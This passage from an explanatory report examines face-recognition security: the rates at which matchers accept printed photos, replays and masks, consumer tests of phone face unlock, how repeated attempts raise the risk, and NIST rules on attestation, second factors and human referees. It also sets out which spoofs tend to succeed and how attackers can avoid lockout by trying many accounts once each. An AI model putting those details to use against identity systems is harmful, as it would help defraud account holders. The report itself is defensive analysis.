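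Changes from copying, such as shifted colours and lost detail, resemble the differences in lighting and camera that these networks have learned to ignore. Two of the five matchers also converted each picture to greyscale first, which removed any colour evidence.

The three networks accepted more than 90% of the attacks, and often more than 98%. An earlier European research project, TABULA RASA, had found that more accurate matchers tended to be more vulnerable. Newer measurements mostly agree for prints and screens but vary more for masks. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, review studies of matchers without attack detection:

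| Attack | Share the matchers accepted |
|---|---|
| Prints and replays | Over 90%, with few exceptions |
| 3D masks | Over 78% for most matchers; 65.7% for one |
| Custom silicone masks | 28.2% at most |

One matcher accepted fewer printed photos and replays because it was worse at recognising people, and it also refused many genuine users at the same threshold. In the SOTERIA dataset, a popular matcher accepted 89% of attacks.

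The figure for silicone masks comes from two commercial matchers set to accept 1 in 1,000 ordinary impostors. When set to accept only 1 in 10,000, they rejected all the masks. This is encouraging because NIST requires a setting at least that strict, but the masks represented only eight people. If each mask counted as one independent trial, eight failed attacks would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. The masks may have matched less often than prints because a print reproduces the victim's photograph directly, whereas a mask maker has to recreate the face.

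A matcher that accepts 90% of printed photos would stop only a tenth of the ones the liveness check misses. It might stop even fewer, because the most accurate copies are likely to do well in both checks.

Matchers also differ in how well they match selfies to identity documents. In the first phase of the DHS rally, 10 of 16 products met all the minimum requirements for this task, and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some had trouble even cropping the portrait from the document.

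### Account takeover, false accounts and evasion

In an account takeover, the attacker impersonates an existing customer, perhaps to move money or register a new phone. The attacker has to match a reference the bank already holds. The bank also knows which devices the customer normally uses, and the customer may notice the theft and complain.

Opening an account in another person's name is different because the reference image comes from the document the applicant submits. The bank has no history to compare with, and the victim may not learn of the account until a debt appears. Liveness checks also don't detect a forged document that carries the applicant's own portrait, because the applicant is live and matches the portrait. Only the document check can stop that fraud, and most products in the DHS rally did poorly at document checks.

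A strict matching threshold hinders an impersonator but helps someone evading a watchlist or enrolling twice. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow identity providers to search existing records for duplicates if no more than 1 in 1,000 searches returns a false match. With a million honest applicants, that could mean 1,000 false alarms, so a person must review a match before the provider refuses anyone. But if an altered face matches nobody, the search raises no alarm, so the reviewer never sees it.

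### What consumer tests of phones found

The clearest public evidence of missed attacks comes from consumer organisations that test face unlock on phones. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that Britain's Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133 of them (64%) with a printed photo of the owner. The share unlocked was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. In an earlier count, published in *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, Which? unlocked 19 of 48 phones.

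TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) gives a similar figure from a body it calls the Consumers' Association. A photo unlocked 92 of 133 phones, or 69%, up from 43% three years earlier. The two sets of tests may include some of the same models. The figures depend on which phones the testers chose, so the increase does not prove that manufacturers weakened their software.

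These tests show that the photo worked, but not which part of the phone's software failed. A phone may have had no liveness check, a weak one or a loose threshold. Which? cites the lack of depth information in ordinary cameras, and phones that map the face in three dimensions, such as those with Apple's Face ID, are much harder to fool. But Speight also describes Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 as significantly more secure despite using an ordinary camera, and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed where the S25 range had failed. An ordinary camera can therefore be enough to stop a printed photo. A phone can use several frames of the face while unlocking, so these results do not show whether a single selfie would also be enough.

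Which? says a thief who unlocked one of the weaker phones could read messages, look through photos of documents and use the owner's email to reset passwords, but it doesn't report any cases of this happening. Most UK banking apps, and Google Wallet, detect a low-security face unlock and ask for a fingerprint or PIN instead. Fairphone told Which? that its face unlock belongs to Android's Class 1, a tier meant for convenience, and that Android blocks it in financial apps. Motorola's phones also require a code after a restart or four hours without use.

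It is often hard to establish that a liveness check failed in a real fraud. A customer who finds money missing can't tell whether the thief used a mask, injected a video, stole a PIN or persuaded a help-desk worker to reset the account. Investigators would need the images and device records from the session to find out, and even then a good fake might look genuine to them.

### How repeated attempts raise the risk

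If each attempt independently has a probability p of getting past the liveness check, the chance that at least one of n attempts does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 2% miss rate, ten attempts give 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker is likely to use the same instrument, phone and room each time. Suppose instead that nine in ten instruments never work and the tenth works on 20% of attempts. The average miss rate is still 2%, but repetition helps much less:

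| Attempts | Every instrument works 2% of the time | One in ten works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

The right-hand column never exceeds 10%, because an attacker with a useless instrument can't succeed by trying again. But an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it, perhaps against other accounts. Attackers can also change their approach after each failure, so even the left-hand column is not an upper limit.

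The sign-in volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) limits consecutive failed biometric attempts. After five failures, or ten if the system has attack detection that meets NIST's requirements, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with such detection, it must switch off biometric sign-in and offer another method if one is available.

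These limits are generous. The delays between the tenth attempt and the hundredth add up to only 45 minutes. NIST recommends that fewer than 7% of impostor attacks succeed, but at a 7% success rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Organisations may allow fewer attempts, and NIST does not let them rely on face verification alone.

A stricter limit on failed attempts would lock out more genuine users. In Howard and colleagues' low-light test, one product flagged 66% of genuine iPhone users. If each attempt were independent, 12.5% of genuine iPhone users would fail five times in a row, and more would if the same people failed every time. An attacker can also lock the real owner out by failing on purpose. To reduce this risk, NIST suggests making users wait longer between attempts as failures add up, or checking whether the network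 address, location and timing of an attempt fit the customer's usual pattern.

A limit on attempts per account doesn't stop an attacker who tries many accounts once each. With a 2% miss rate, one attempt on each of 1,000 accounts would get past the liveness check about 20 times, and no account would record a second failure. An operator also needs to count attempts by device or network. These counts are even more important when someone is opening an account, because there is no existing account to count against. Attacks at scale are also one reason NIST prefers the comparison to happen on the user's own device instead of a central server.

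### Getting more evidence from the camera

A system can make an attack harder by collecting more than one ordinary picture, but each method leaves a gap and has a cost.

| Control | Evidence it adds | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several frames | Movement, depth from parallax, sometimes a pulse | Some videos and well-made masks | Longer capture and more data to send |
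| Active prompts | A response to an unexpected request | A mask wearer who can follow the prompt | More time and more refusals, especially of older users |
| Depth sensor | The shape of the face | A mask with a realistic shape | Hardware that most devices lack |
| Infrared camera | How the surface reflects infrared light | A material that reflects it much as skin does | Hardware that most devices lack |

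In the DHS tests, active products were slow and often refused genuine users. A bank might therefore use prompts only for risky transactions, such as registering a new phone, so that most customers never see them. The bank would then depend on the software that decides which transactions are risky.

Requiring a phone with a depth sensor also raises a question of fairness, because it would exclude customers who could not afford one. If a bank let those customers use an ordinary camera instead, an attacker could do the same. The sensor fully protects an account only if the bank requires it for every sign-in to that account.

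### Checking that the image came from a real camera

None of these measures is enough if an attacker can replace the camera's output with a false image or video. NIST requires remote identity providers to look for signs of this, such as a virtual camera, software imitating a phone, or a phone whose built-in restrictions the user has removed. Providers must also encrypt the connection and check the images for manipulation.

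A stronger check is attestation, in which the device uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself. The statement may cover the manufacturer, the state of the software and the type of camera. The server uses the matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered it. NIST recommends, but does not require, device attestation or another way of authenticating the camera for remote identity checks. However, when a central server compares faces at sign-in, the server must authenticate the camera or device before it captures the face.

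Attestation confirms where the image came from, but not what was in front of the lens. A genuine phone that photographs a print still produces a valid attestation, so the system also needs a liveness check. The liveness check gives some protection against injection, because an injected image also has to look live, but NIST warns that this is not sufficient in every case. Strict device checks may also reject honest users whose phones are old or modified.

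Like a liveness detector, software that looks for manipulated images can miss forgeries that differ from those available to its developers. NIST requires providers to test it on forged and genuine images, record which forgeries they used and how many it missed, and share these results on request with organisations that rely on the service. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added injection detection to its criteria. Laboratories can test products against the European specification CEN/TS 18099.

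Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that DHS extended its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents in September 2026. The earlier results for prints, screens and masks are a poor guide to how products will do. The new results will be most useful if they separate deepfakes shown on a screen from injected ones.

### Asking for something besides a face

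Anyone can photograph a person's face or find a picture of it online, and the person can't replace their face as they would a stolen password. NIST therefore allows biometric sign-in only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or a security key. If an attacker had a 2% chance of getting past the face check and an independent 1% chance of having the victim's phone, the chance of both would be 1 in 5,000.

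The protection is much weaker if one missed attack can defeat both controls. A thief who steals the phone has the physical authenticator. NIST requires the user to unlock the phone and approve the sign-in as separate steps, but allows the same face or PIN for both. On a phone with weak face unlock, one photo might therefore pass both steps unless the system rejects weak face checks for sensitive uses, as Android does for financial apps.

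Customers also lose physical authenticators, so the bank needs a way to restore access, and an attacker may target that process instead of the face check. NIST requires services to offer a way to sign in without biometrics. This helps people whom the face check rejects, but the alternative has to be equally secure.

A new applicant has no registered phone, so the provider can instead send a confirmation code to an address or phone number that it has verified independently. The code needs at least six digits, which gives a single random guess at most a one-in-a-million chance of success. Under NIST's rules, a code sent to a phone can remain valid for ten minutes, and one sent to a postal address in the contiguous United States for 21 days. The post is slow. A code also shows only that the applicant can receive messages at that address or number, and a relative or flatmate may be able to do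 the same.

Digital documents can replace part of the photographic evidence. Kimery (2026) reports in *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* that Login.gov has added mobile driver's licences as part of a wider expansion of cryptographic, biometric and device-based defences. The issuing authority signs the data in a mobile licence, so a service can check the signature instead of judging a photograph of a plastic card. This makes forging a licence much harder, but the service still has to confirm that the person holding the phone is the licence's owner. People without a digital licence also need another way to prove their identity.

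### Sending difficult cases to a person

A trained reviewer can look at evidence the detector did not consider, such as an odd background or a mismatch between the applicant's answers and the document. NIST requires providers to train staff who compare faces, test them every year and include difficult cases such as twins and relatives. In a live video interview, staff must watch for delays, poor synchronisation and inconsistent skin tones. They must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move in a certain way.

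Reviewers are expensive, and they can miss the same convincing copies that the software misses. An attacker can also try to deceive or pressure the reviewer. NIST's training for staff who handle exceptions covers signs of distress, confusion and coercion, because the applicant may be acting on someone else's instructions.

Human help is also available to users who are wrongly refused. NIST recommends that providers offer "trusted referees", staff trained to verify the identity of applicants who cannot get through the automated process. They may help people with disabilities, older people, people without the usual documents and victims of identity theft. Another person may also vouch for the applicant, but the provider must first verify the identity of the person vouching to at least the standard required for the applicant.

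Attackers could easily bypass the liveness check if referees approved everyone the software refused. NIST therefore requires a record of why each case went to a referee, what evidence the applicant presented and what the referee decided. A provider can use these records to check whether referees are mainly helping genuine users or whether suspected attackers are deliberately failing the automated check to reach them.
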